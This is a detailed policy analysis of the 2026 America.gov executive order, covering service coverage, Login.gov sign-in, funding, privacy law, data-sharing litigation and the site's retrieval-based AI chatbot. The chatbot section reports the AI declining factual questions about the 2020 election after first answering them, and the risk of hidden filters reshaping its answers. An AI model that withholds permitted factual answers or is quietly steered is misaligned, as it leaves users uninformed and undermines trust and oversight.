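The same limit applies to Medicaid and unemployment insurance, which states also administer. The order covers Medicare because it is federal, so a low-income retiree with both Medicare and Medicaid could find Medicare on America.gov but have to go to the state for Medicaid. Whether the order covers Affordable Care Act insurance depends on the state, since about thirty states use the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, and the rest run their own.

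This is a serious gap in a "single point of entry", because the people who deal with government most often tend to need several kinds of help at once, and much of that help comes through the states. Congress could attach conditions to the money it gives states, and states could join voluntarily, as some have joined Login.gov. Robles (2026) reports in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* that a group of former government technology leaders has proposed changing the eligibility and enrollment systems behind both federal and state programs.

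The order also leaves telephone, mail and office services in place, but it is unclear whether people who use them count toward the 100,000. For example, far more than 100,000 people a year apply for a first passport, which still requires a visit in person. If OMB counts everyone who uses a service, the order will cover this application as soon as the State Department puts it online. If OMB counts only online users, the order won't apply until enough people use the online version. The department wants to use America.gov anyway, but a reluctant agency could use an online-only count to delay.

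### How many services pass the threshold

There is no official count of covered services, and the government-wide statistics are too general to produce one. GSA's guide *Requirements for delivering a digital-first public experience* reports about 2 billion visits to federal websites a month and more than 400 million individuals, families, businesses and organizations served a year. It doesn't break down either figure by service. The guide also says those visits amount to more than 80 billion hours of interactions, which would be 40 hours per visit if both figures are monthly, so it is a poor basis for an estimate.

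OMB has designated nearly 40 "high impact" service providers, many of which run more than one large service. This suggests that the order covers at least several dozen services, even excluding those of the Department of War. The total could reach the hundreds if OMB counts each type of application separately.

The records that agencies file under the Paperwork Reduction Act contain better data. Before an agency can use a form with the public, it must estimate how many people will fill it in each year, and OMB publishes the estimates. Someone could sort those forms by size and remove the exempt agencies. The estimates would be too high, because they include businesses and people who mail the form, and the list would miss services that don't use a form. But OMB could check the agencies' own counts against it.

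## What agencies must do, and by when

The order's only reported deadline is for OMB, which must issue its implementation memo within 90 days of the signing, by 28 December 2026. No date has been reported for agencies to connect their services to America.gov. Agencies do have dates for adopting Login.gov, but those come from M-26-18 rather than the order.

Trump set detailed dates in the veterans' order, but for America.gov he set a goal and left OMB to turn it into instructions. The order alone doesn't specify, for example, when the Social Security Administration has to accept card applications through the site.

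### The duties in sequence

FedScoop reported that Trump directed the heads of GSA and the National Design Studio, together with the OMB director, to make America.gov the "single point of entry" to covered services. FedScoop doesn't mention a lead among the three. If there is none, it could be hard to say who is responsible for a delay.

It is debatable whether the three offices have already completed this task. America.gov opened on the morning of the signing, and people can start there with any question. But the order is about access to services, and at launch the chatbot mostly told people where to find them. The plan to take applications in early 2027 comes from Gebbia and the site. No published account of the order describes it as a legal deadline, so the offices could probably miss it without disobeying the president.

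GSA must also integrate Login.gov, "including using Login.gov as the authentication service for America.gov" (section 4(b), according to Bureaucracy Times). Two days after the launch, *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* (Kimery, 2026) described Login.gov as the site's authentication layer, although visitors didn't yet need to sign in. On 5 November, FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reported that the shared sign-in was still to come. Mary Bati, the Studio's top IT official, called it "one of the biggest things" in the site's second phase.

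This may still be one of the easier duties in the order. Login.gov handles more than 733 million sign-ins a year for over 700 government applications, according to the *Login.gov Press Kit*. America.gov would be one more application. Arranging what people can do after they sign in is harder because it depends on the other agencies.

Most of the agencies' work comes after OMB's memo. Tyulyubaeva (2026) reports in *Трамп запускает единое цифровое окно*, for the Russian state news site Vesti, that the administration will work out a procedure within 90 days, and agencies will then connect their online services and protect users' personal data. Agencies must also complete the Login.gov integration that M-26-18 requires, a duty that Bureaucracy Times places in section 5(b)(iii).

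Agencies must protect personal data whenever they exchange it. The rules that Greenberg Traurig lists for integration all concern signing in, except the Privacy Act, which is mainly about what agencies do with people's records afterward.

| Who must act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GSA, the National Design Studio and OMB | Establish America.gov as the single point of entry to covered services | None reported |
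| GSA | Make Login.gov the authentication service for America.gov (section 4(b)) | None reported |
| OMB | Issue the implementation memo | 28 December 2026 |
| Agencies | Connect covered services to America.gov | None reported; follows OMB's memo |
| Agencies | Complete Login.gov integration (section 5(b)(iii)) | 31 August 2027 for existing high impact services and 31 August 2028 for others, both under M-26-18 |
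| Agencies | Protect personal data and comply with the Privacy Act | None reported; a continuing duty |

America.gov is planned to start taking applications in early 2027, but agencies with a high impact service have until the end of August to put Login.gov on their existing websites, and other agencies have another year. An agency could therefore meet every Login.gov deadline and still have no shared sign-in when America.gov starts taking applications. The first services to connect will probably be ones that already use Login.gov.

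### Three levels of integration

"Integration" could mean anything from a hyperlink to software that passes applications between agencies. Gebbia's example of a newlywed helps show the difference. Suppose Ruth takes her husband's surname when she marries. She has to change her Social Security record, which the IRS uses to check the name on her tax return, and she wants a passport in her new name.

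If the agencies only provide links, America.gov can show Ruth which forms she needs and where to find them. She then visits the Social Security Administration and State Department websites and gives each agency her old name, her new name and her marriage certificate. The agencies have to keep their web pages accurate but need no new software. The chatbot offered roughly this when it opened.

With a shared sign-in, Ruth doesn't need a separate account with each agency. She signs in to America.gov with Login.gov and follows a link to the Social Security Administration. The agency's website sends her browser to Login.gov, which detects that she has just signed in and sends the browser back with a short-lived code. The agency's server exchanges the code for a digitally signed message that identifies her account and contains the details she has agreed to share. The server then checks the signature,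 finds her record and opens her account page.

Ruth still has to fill in the agency's form, and then another at the State Department. America.gov has no record of whether she finished either. If she has verified her identity on Login.gov, her account there will presumably also show her old name until she updates it.

The version Gebbia described needs an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one organization's software send requests to another's. Ruth would fill in one form on America.gov and upload her certificate once. America.gov would then send her answers to each agency in the format it requires. Each agency's system would check the submission and return either a receipt number or a list of errors. America.gov could later use the receipt number to request the status and show Ruth that her Social Security record was up to date but the State Department wanted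 a new photo. FedScoop reported that Gebbia's plan for 2027 included this tracking.

The government already has systems like this. Commercial tax software sends returns to the IRS and receives an acceptance or a rejection with an error code. The Department of Veterans Affairs lets approved outside software submit disability claims and check their status. In each case, one agency sets the format and receives the form, but Ruth's name change involves two agencies with different forms and rules of evidence.

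Those rules could be harder to change than the software. Both agencies have normally asked for the original marriage certificate or a certified copy, since a scan is easy to alter. To accept Ruth's upload, they would have to relax that practice or confirm the marriage with the office that recorded it. The president can tell them to work on this, but an agency whose regulations require the paper document would have to amend those regulations. Ruth would still have to change her driver's license separately, because her state issues it.

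### What the order requires and what it leaves to OMB

The order requires a shared sign-in. GSA must use Login.gov on America.gov, and agencies must adopt it on the websites that M-26-18 covers. A link alone is therefore not enough for a covered service where individuals sign in for themselves.

It is much less clear that agencies must accept forms from America.gov. An agency could argue that a link and a shared sign-in already make the site a "point of entry", since people don't have to complete their business where they enter. The best argument against this reading is the order's purpose. According to Tyulyubaeva, the administration said people would be able to sign in, get answers and submit requests without visiting individual agencies' websites. They could hardly do that unless America.gov could pass their requests to the agencies.

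Still, a statement of purpose usually helps interpret a duty rather than create one, and no reported provision mentions an API. OMB can decide in its memo whether agencies must provide one, and its answer can vary by service. An API makes sense for a form that millions of people submit each year. For a service with 120,000 users and a very old database, a link and a shared sign-in might be a better use of money for some time.

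### What the implementation memo needs to contain

The published accounts give few details of what the memo must contain, beyond instructions for agencies on how to connect. M-26-18 suggests what OMB might include, such as dated tasks, priority for high impact services and a procedure for agencies that can't comply. The America.gov memo will also have to explain what counts as being connected.

It also needs to divide responsibility between America.gov and the agencies, especially when something goes wrong. For example, Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with low incomes who are older or have disabilities, generally can't begin until the month after someone applies. If an applicant submits her form on America.gov on 31 January and the Social Security Administration's system receives it on 1 February, she could lose a month's payment. To prevent this, the agency would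 have to count the form as filed when she submitted it on America.gov.

Agencies will also have to maintain their connections to America.gov. When Congress changes who qualifies for a benefit, for example, the agency has to revise its form, and if the version on America.gov stays the same, people will submit applications that the agency can't process. In the veterans' order, Trump dealt with a similar problem by requiring that discharge records be shared "at all times thereafter". OMB could likewise make each agency responsible for keeping its connection working.

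OMB could also decide how to measure progress. On the day he signed the America.gov order, Trump also signed one that tells agencies to cut invasive mosquitoes in Washington by 90% and ticks by 50% by 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig. The America.gov order has no reported target of that kind. OMB might count the services that agencies have connected, but counting a link the same as a complete application would encourage agencies to add links. The share of people who finish an application without leaving the site would be a better measure, though harder for agencies to collect.

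### Who pays

Agencies have to pay for this work from funds that Congress has already provided. Recent executive orders almost always require agencies to carry them out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency with no money it can lawfully spend on a task can wait until it has some. The limit would apply even without the phrase, because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation and the Antideficiency Act prohibits officials from committing more than Congress has provided.

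Agencies can't use a lack of available money as a general excuse for delay. Suppose an agency has $30 million for its websites, and connecting a service to America.gov would cost $2 million. Even if the agency would rather spend that money on a redesign, the money is still available, because the agency can postpone the redesign. But if Congress provided all $30 million specifically to replace a payment system, the agency can't spend any of it on America.gov.

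The two agencies in Ruth's case are funded differently. The Social Security Administration pays most of its running costs from trust funds, within a limit that Congress sets each year, while applicants' fees pay for most of the State Department's passport work. Neither agency can simply cover the other's share of the cost of a joint form. GSA could charge agencies for the central system, as it does for Login.gov, or perhaps use the appropriation that supports USA.gov.

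The order also came long after agencies had planned their spending for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, two days after the signing. Agencies normally send OMB their requests for the following year in September, so most had probably prepared their fiscal 2028 requests before the order. OMB can adjust those requests during the autumn, but fiscal 2028 doesn't start until October 2027, months after America.gov is due to begin taking applications. Unless Congress provides extra money sooner, agencies will mostly have to take the first year's costs from other projects.

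### How OMB can press a slow agency

No published account of the order mentions a penalty for failing to connect a service, but OMB has considerable power over agencies' technology budgets. Under the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, OMB's director can recommend less money for an agency's information technology, reduce the amounts OMB releases during the year, and appoint an outside agent to contract for the agency's technology. Agencies also need OMB's approval for most forms they use with the public, usually every three years, so OMB could ask how a form will work on America.gov before renewing approval.

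Cutting an agency's technology funding, the harshest of these measures, could easily backfire by making it harder for the agency to connect to America.gov. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also limits the president's power to withhold money Congress has appropriated. OMB is more likely to start by asking for regular progress reports or publishing a list of missing services. If that failed, the White House could call the agency head, whom the president can usually dismiss.

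The 2015 sign-on law gives reason to doubt that deadlines alone will be enough. Its December 2016 deadline for agencies passed before GSA had launched Login.gov, and almost ten years later OMB was still setting new deadlines, even though a statute has more legal force than an executive order. The main difference now is Trump's personal interest in the project. While that interest lasts, it may matter more to an agency head than whether the instruction comes from a statute or an order.

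OMB also has a deadline, which only the president can enforce. OMB was slow to issue guidance on the 21st Century IDEA Act, and a late implementation memo for this order would probably delay the agencies, because they would not know what to build.

### Why citizens can't enforce the order

If Ruth sued to make the Social Security Administration connect its services, a judge would almost certainly dismiss the case. Executive orders normally end with a statement that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government. Courts also tend to treat orders about internal management as a matter between the president and his subordinates. Ruth could still complain to her member of Congress.

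She would have a better case if an agency broke a statute while carrying out the order. The Privacy Act allows people to sue over certain misuses of their records, and the Administrative Procedure Act allows challenges to unlawful agency decisions. The order would not be a valid defense. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to slow the integration of services than to speed it up.

### What a later president could undo

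Trump or any later president can amend or revoke the order at any time, without congressional consent, public comment or a stated reason. In July 2025, for example, Trump revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed that January, according to Greenberg Traurig.

Revoking the order would end agencies' duty to connect their services to America.gov, but they would still have to use GSA's sign-on platform under the 2015 law, and OMB would still have to maintain a public portal under the E-Government Act. M-26-18 would remain in force until OMB withdrew it. Its last deadline for adopting Login.gov falls almost five months before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, so shared sign-in should be largely complete by then.

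Whether America.gov survived under a new president would depend partly on how deeply agencies had connected to it. If it mostly offered links, the new president could send visitors to USA.gov instead with little disruption. Closing America.gov would be much harder if people were using it to submit applications, especially where an agency had already shut down its own online form.

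## Sign-in and personal data under the order

At the launch of America.gov, Joe Gebbia said that people didn't need to log in and that the site did not track them. He also called it "private by design", FedScoop reported. But the order Trump signed at the same event describes a site where people sign in through a government-run identity service. Three days later, Bureaucracy Times concluded that both descriptions could be true. Gebbia was describing the question box that opened on the morning of the launch, and the order describes what the site is meant to become.

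Suppose Ruth loses her Social Security card. The chatbot needs only her question to tell her how to replace it, but the Social Security Administration has to know who she is and where to mail the new card. Ordering a replacement can't be anonymous under any design, because a stranger could then order her card.

Once America.gov takes applications, Ruth might ask several questions anonymously and then sign in to apply. The launch claims, as reported, don't cover this case. If the site carries her questions into the signed-in session, perhaps to fill in part of the form, they become attached to her name. GSA could avoid this by starting a new session at sign-in, or by asking her before carrying the questions over.

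### What the privacy notice covers

A notice above the chat box reminds people to "share only what's needed". It says that the site may use their approximate location and that its "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses". America.gov itself may cache its answers for up to two hours, filing them under a hash of the question without storing the question's wording. The site's privacy page says that it uses no web tracking and saves no conversations, according to Robles, whose report Bureaucracy Times cites.

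A cache is a temporary store of answers. If a thousand people ask the same question in an afternoon, the site can generate one answer and reuse it, which is faster and cheaper than running the AI model a thousand times. To reuse answers, the site must identify repeated questions, and it can use a hash to do this without storing the questions themselves.

A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. When a question arrives, America.gov can compute its code and look for a match in the cache.

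The hash hides a question well only if the question is hard to guess. Someone who obtained the cache could hash "How do I replace my Social Security card?" and check whether the resulting code was in it. The same method works on a question containing a Social Security number if the rest of the wording is easy to guess. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can try them all in about a second with a common hash function. Adding a secret key to the calculation would defeat this attack unless the attacker also had the key. The notice doesn't specify the type of hash.

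The hash also doesn't hide the answer. America.gov has to store the response in a form it can show to the next person, and a response often repeats the question ("To appeal the end of your disability benefits, …"). For most questions the risk is small, because the cached answer needn't be connected to whoever asked and disappears within two hours.

Uploads are more of a concern because they can identify the person asking the question. The site invites people to upload a letter from the IRS, which has their name and address and may include part of a Social Security number. Google's or xAI's model has to process that letter to explain it, even if neither company keeps a copy. FedScoop asked the White House how it protects privacy and what contracts cover the AI models, but did not immediately get answers. The promise that providers keep nothing presumably depends on those contracts.

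### The promise against a central system of records

Trump promised in section 2(c) of the order, as quoted by Bureaucracy Times, that unified access would not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people". The Privacy Act of 1974 defines a "system of records" as a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier.

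The word "retrieves" limits what counts as a system of records. *Privacy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court held that an agency must actually look people up by name, not just be able to. America.gov's cache is therefore probably not a system of records, because the site searches it by the hash of a question. People who ask anonymous questions would then depend mostly on the site's own notice for protection, while a statute protects those who apply for benefits.

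Systems of records are common. NARA, the agency that runs the National Archives, listed 41 of its own in 2013. For each one, an agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register that describes where the system is, whom it covers, what it contains and how the agency uses it. The agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose the law gives it. People can see their records and ask for corrections. (The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does little for someone applying for a visa.)

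The Act also forbids agencies from disclosing a record without the person's written consent, subject to a dozen exceptions. The broadest is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the information. An agency can add a routine use by publishing it and allowing 30 days for comment, so it can change the limits on sharing fairly easily. Agencies also need a written agreement for computer matching, where they compare their records automatically to check, for example, who qualifies for a benefit. They generally have to verify a match and notify the person before cutting off payments.

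In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data center that would combine statistical records from several agencies. Congress objected so strongly that it was never built, and the proposal was one reason Congress later passed the Act. Section 2(c) seems meant to reassure people that America.gov is not a similar plan to centralize data.

What the promise rules out depends on what "centralized" means. Login.gov is already a system of records that one agency runs and that covers at least tens of millions of people. It doesn't break the promise, because it existed before the order and holds sign-in and identity data rather than benefit files. The plan to let people track their applications on America.gov is a harder case. If GSA stored a list of everything a user had applied for and looked it up by their account, that list would be a fairly centralized system of records. GSA could avoid this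 by having America.gov request the status from each agency whenever the user opened the page and delete it when they left.

The promise in section 2(c), like the rest of the order, almost certainly gives Ruth no right to sue. She could sue under the Privacy Act, but to win damages she would have to show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and caused her actual harm, usually financial.

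### What a shared sign-in records

Bureaucracy Times objected that even if every agency keeps its own records, "a single credential would open all of them", and the order doesn't specify what logs that credential would generate. The promise doesn't address this objection, which the blog labeled as its own inference.

Some logging is unavoidable. When Ruth signs in to an agency's website with Login.gov, the service has to record which website sent her so that it can send her back. It also needs the time, her internet address and some details of her device to detect when a stranger in another country tries her password. In a 2021 cybersecurity memorandum, OMB told agencies to keep many such logs for 30 months so that they could investigate break-ins discovered long afterwards.

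Ruth can also see some of this information on her Login.gov account page, which lists her recent activity and the government services she has connected to her account. GSA's published notice for Login.gov covers her email address and phone number and, if she has verified her identity, her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. Login.gov does not receive her medical file from Veterans Affairs or her earnings record from Social Security.

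The list of services a person signs in to through Login.gov can reveal a lot about them. Sign-ins for veterans' health care, a small business loan and disaster aid suggest that the person served in the military, needs money for a business and was affected by a disaster. No single agency had that list when each ran its own sign-in, and it will get longer as agencies adopt Login.gov under M-26-18.

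The argument that a shared sign-in lets agencies combine their files is weaker. Login.gov gives each agency a different code for the same person, so two agencies can't match records by comparing codes. That protects people who have only a basic account. But agencies that pay benefits usually hold a person's Social Security number. They could match their files on that number long before Login.gov existed, and it is mostly the law that stops them.

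Theft is also a risk. *Government Databases*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, lists past breaches, including the 2015 loss of more than 22 million records on individuals from the Office of Personnel Management. Separate records limit the damage from such a breach, because a thief who gets into one agency's database doesn't get the others. A shared sign-in doesn't change this, but it makes each account more valuable to steal, because someone with Ruth's password and phone could try every agency she deals with.

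GSA has some safeguards against these risks. Login.gov asks for a second factor and encrypts verified identity data with a key that depends on the user's password, so a copied database would be hard to read. This protects Ruth's Social Security number but not necessarily the history of where she signed in. An agency can also ask her to authenticate again before she changes something important, such as the bank account that receives her pension.

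People can spread their dealings with agencies over several accounts, at least for services that don't check their identity, or use a commercial sign-in provider where an agency still offers one. But the order makes Login.gov the authentication service for America.gov itself, so people who want to avoid Login.gov will probably have to apply on the agency's own website, or by phone or mail.

The sign-in service may also share information between agencies in future. A diagram in the August 2026 edition of the *Login.gov Program Roadmap* includes sharing updates to users' details and "fraud / threat signals", but doesn't show which functions already exist and which are planned. Sharing updates could save Ruth from reporting a new address several times. Sharing fraud signals could stop a thief at a second agency after the first one notices him, but a false alarm could lock Ruth out of several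 services at once. GSA would need to give her a quick way to get the mistake corrected, which matters as much to her as who can read the log.

Two days after the launch, Kimery reported that Login.gov's code raised questions about tracking. The "no web tracking" pledge on America.gov's privacy page may not cover the pages where people sign in.

### Mehmet Oz's plan for verified identities

At the launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), gave the most specific account of how sign-in and personal data might connect. Under his plan, people would prove who they are through Login.gov, and CMS, Social Security and Veterans Affairs would then receive the verified identity. Bureaucracy Times credits this to Robles's report.

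The modest version of the plan is close to what Login.gov already does when Ruth agrees to share her verified details with a new agency. She decides each time, and her benefit records stay where they are. Her agreement also satisfies the Privacy Act's consent rule if GSA records it properly. In M-26-18, Vought pointed agencies to an earlier OMB memorandum on getting that consent digitally.

A more ambitious version would send her details to all three agencies as soon as she verified her identity. This would be convenient for a disabled veteran approaching 65, who may well need all three, but most people don't need them all. Someone who only wants a Medicare card has no reason to give Veterans Affairs a verified copy of their details, and the agency would have trouble showing that it needed them.

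The reported plan covers only identity data. In the Medicare demonstration at the same launch, the applicant also allowed the site to fetch records from all three agencies. Some of that exchange is routine, since Social Security already handles Medicare enrollment. But if the agencies automatically compare their records to decide whether someone qualifies, the rules on computer matching may also apply, and a consent button may not satisfy them.

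### The March 2025 order on information silos

On 20 March 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told agencies to share records. Eighteen months later, he promised not to centralize them. Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026) lists the 2025 order among several on data sharing. Another on the list, signed on 25 March 2025, directed the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration to help states find unqualified voters on their rolls.

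The silos order requires agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) states that this includes "sharing and consolidation" of records between agencies. Agency heads must also ensure access to data from state programs that receive federal money, even when a third party holds the database.

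Section 2(c) is a promise about what access through America.gov will create, while the silos order covers records that agencies hold, however they got them. The two orders therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the promise offers limited reassurance. If someone applies for a benefit through America.gov and the agency stores the application in its own system, as section 2(c) implies, officials elsewhere in the government can ask for that record under the silos order, just as they could if it had arrived by mail. No published account of the America.gov order mentions an exemption for information collected through the site.

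Both orders are subject to acts of Congress, so the main limits on such a request come from the Privacy Act and from laws on particular records, such as tax returns.

### How courts have ruled

The first major dispute began shortly before the silos order, in February 2025, when two unions and a retirees' group sued to keep Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) staff out of Social Security's records. A federal judge in Maryland blocked most of the access, finding that the groups would probably win under the Privacy Act. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the block while the case continued, in a short unsigned order that did not decide whether the access was lawful. *How Donald Trump launched a new push to amass US government data* describes the order as a ruling in favor of access, which is right only about its effect.

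The government's critics gained better evidence in January 2026, when the Justice Department told the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

Tax records have stricter protection than most. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed that the IRS could give immigration authorities the addresses of people they were looking for. A federal judge in Washington paused the sharing in November 2025 and later found that the IRS had broken the law on tax confidentiality more than 42,000 times. In February 2026 an appeals court in a separate case refused to block the agreement, because it thought the law probably allowed the IRS to supply addresses. The two rulings are compatible, because an agency can break the law while carrying out a lawful agreement.

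States have had some success protecting the records they hold. In October 2025 a judge in San Francisco stopped the Department of Agriculture from cutting funds to states that had sued over its demand for data on people receiving food assistance. In December the administration was still threatening to withhold money from states that did not provide this information. Another judge in the same court had blocked the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in the states that sued, but at the end of 2025 he allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses.

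Most of these rulings were interim, and none struck down the silos order as a whole. Judges considered each exchange of data separately, under the law for that kind of record. They would probably treat America.gov the same way, so a ruling on sharing addresses from tax records gives little guidance on whether Veterans Affairs may send a discharge record to Medicare.

### Privacy groups' objections and the administration's case

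Most of the privacy groups' objections concern the silos order and DOGE, and several predate America.gov. The ACLU (2025) warned that the silos order would open state records on food assistance, Medicaid and public education to the federal government. It was also concerned about unemployment claims, which contain wage records, identification documents and the reasons people lost their jobs. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that an executive order can't override privacy laws passed by Congress.

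Harper (2026), of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, wrote in March that the administration was on its way to creating a central database of intimate details about every US resident, fully searchable by AI. The foundation was suing for documents about the plans, which suggests that outsiders still had to infer much about them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described a "digital watchtower" in *The Trump Administration Is Using Americans’ Sensitive Data* and called on Congress to write a modern law with clear rights and binding duties.

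The administration defends data sharing mainly as a way to fight fraud. This is a serious reason, since GAO has estimated that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, and agencies catch some of it by comparing records. If one database lists a person as dead and another shows them drawing a pension, the case is worth investigating. Vought argued in M-26-18 that universal sign-in through Login.gov would protect privacy as well as resist fraud. For America.gov itself, the administration answers privacy concerns with section 2(c), the privacy notice and Gebbia's assurance that the site is private by design.

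These answers don't fully meet the objection. The groups mainly fear that the government will collect information for one purpose and later use it for another, as it did when it used tax addresses for immigration enforcement. A promise to leave records with the agencies doesn't prevent that. Some of the same people are also involved, which doesn't help trust. Trump said at the launch that the lead engineer on America.gov was Edward Coristine, a member of DOGE, and he credited Elon Musk with the original vision.

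The critics have not shown that America.gov feeds a central database, and at launch the site had no accounts from which to build one. Their claim will be easier to judge when the site starts taking applications. If GSA looks up people's applications by name or account, the Privacy Act requires it to first publish a notice listing what it keeps, for how long and who else may receive it. OMB could use its implementation memo to limit how long Login.gov keeps sign-in histories and to bar agencies from using them for anything except security and fighting fraud.

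## The AI in America.gov and the federal AI policy around it

Joe Gebbia said in launch-day interviews that America.gov runs on the AI models Gemini and Grok. Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Scribner noted that the site doesn't prominently identify its models. It isn't clear which versions the site uses or how it divides questions between them.

Gebbia also told the launch audience that the AI is "trained specifically on one official source of truth", meaning the US government, FedScoop reported. He can't have meant this literally, because Google and xAI trained their models on a vast range of text. Training also wouldn't explain how a change to a government web page could reach the chatbot immediately, as he promised. The site more likely looks up official pages each time someone asks a question and gives them to the model to read.

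### How official pages become an answer

Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose Ruth, who took her husband's surname when she married, asks whether she can renew her passport online. The software has already copied the government's web pages and split them into short passages. A small model has turned each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

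When Ruth's question arrives, the software turns it into a list of numbers in the same way and compares that list with the passages' lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software picks the passages with the highest scores and sends them to Gemini or Grok with her question and, usually, an instruction to answer from those passages and link to them.

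This makes answers more current and easier to check than answers from a model's memory. But the software may still pick the wrong passages. The State Department lets many adults renew their passports online, but not if they are changing their name. Ruth's question doesn't mention her wedding, so the software might find the general rule and miss the exception, giving an answer that matches an official page but is wrong for her. The site encourages people to give their dates, state and circumstances, which would help here. But its privacy notice asks them to share only what is needed, and Ruth has no way of knowing that this includes her wedding.

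Official pages also go out of date. An article in Gizmodo cites an example from a 2024 study of chatbots that work this way. Asked whether the Constitution guarantees a right to abortion, a chatbot might retrieve *Roe v. Wade* and answer yes, although the Supreme Court has overruled that case. Similarly, a chatbot could retrieve an official IRS announcement from 2025 about Direct File, a service that no longer exists.

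Even with the right passages, a model can misread a condition, merge two rules or add something from its training data. The legal research tools in the 2024 study gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had advertised retrieval as the solution to invented citations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those rates are a poor guide to America.gov's accuracy, but the same types of error are still possible.

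Official pages are also sometimes wrong. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on autism and vaccines to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot that accurately summarized the new page would have misled parents.

People who rely on a wrong answer from a federal agency usually bear the loss themselves. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a federal office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. An employee gave him an outdated rule, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him, because Congress had not authorized the payment and an employee's mistake could not change that. Courts would very likely treat a chatbot's mistake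 the same way.

### Tests of accuracy

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics and found that it got some things right and others wrong. A test like this is good for finding particular mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how often the site errs because one doctor chose the questions and there were so few. In a hypothetical example, if the site answered 33 of 37 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 96%.

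Other tests have measured general chatbots, including relatives of the models behind America.gov. The Open Data Institute, a British research group, compared chatbots' answers about UK public services with official sources. The chatbots included Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Haiku and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The answers were generally accurate, but some were badly wrong, especially on specialized or less common questions. The chatbots also rarely responded that they didn't know.

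That pattern matters because the site's users can't tell an unusual question from a routine one. A widow asking about survivor benefits from two federal employers may get an answer worded as confidently as the one about campsites. The institute also found that the models' factual accuracy dropped when researchers made them answer more concisely.

The results on elections were much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on at least one of three measures: accuracy, bias or choice of sources. America.gov should do better on questions about government services because it draws on official pages, which cover services far more fully than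 current affairs.

To measure the site's accuracy, GSA could take a random sample of real questions, have staff at the responsible agencies write the correct answers, and publish the share the chatbot got right for each agency. Since the site is not supposed to keep people's questions, GSA would need to collect them from volunteers or through a separate arrangement.

### The answers on the 2020 election

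On launch day, the chatbot said that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. It later began declining to answer some political questions. Legum (2026) wrote in his newsletter article *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the change came within hours of the launch, and he called it censorship.

When Lotz (2026) reported on the change in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, some users were still getting answers about the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, while others got refusals. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot still corrected some of Trump's other claims, and that there was speculation that the administration had interfered.

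Nobody has published evidence of who made the change or why. A site about government services has good reason to stay out of politics, and America.gov doesn't offer campaign or party information, according to its FAQ, but the result of a past election is neither. The National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the 2020 electoral votes on its website, so the chatbot had the kind of official source it is supposed to use.

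The mixture of answers and refusals looks like the result of a filter added in a hurry. Topic filters often catch one wording of a question and miss another. The site's cache may also have repeated earlier answers for up to two hours, but this can't explain inconsistencies that lasted longer.

America.gov also promises that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. That promise doesn't cover the White House, which isn't a third party and whose influence worries critics most. The chatbot's refusal to discuss 2020 doesn't hurt someone renewing a passport. The more serious concern is that whoever controls the filter can change what the chatbot tells everyone, on any subject, without announcing it. Outsiders can detect changes to a government web page by comparing it with an archived copy, but they can't easily do that with answers that vary from one user to the next.

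### The promise of accurate, reliable and transparent AI

In section 2(e) of the America.gov order, Trump promised that AI ("super intelligence") used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times. The blog does not define those three qualities, and no published account of the order mentions a test or a minimum score.

The words have fairly clear ordinary meanings, however. An accurate chatbot gives correct answers, and a reliable one gives the same correct answer when two people ask the same thing, which America.gov failed to do on the 2020 election. Transparency could mean several things, and the site offers only some of them. Its links let users check where an answer came from, but users can't readily find out which model wrote it. The site would be more transparent if it published its accuracy tests and the list of topics it declines.

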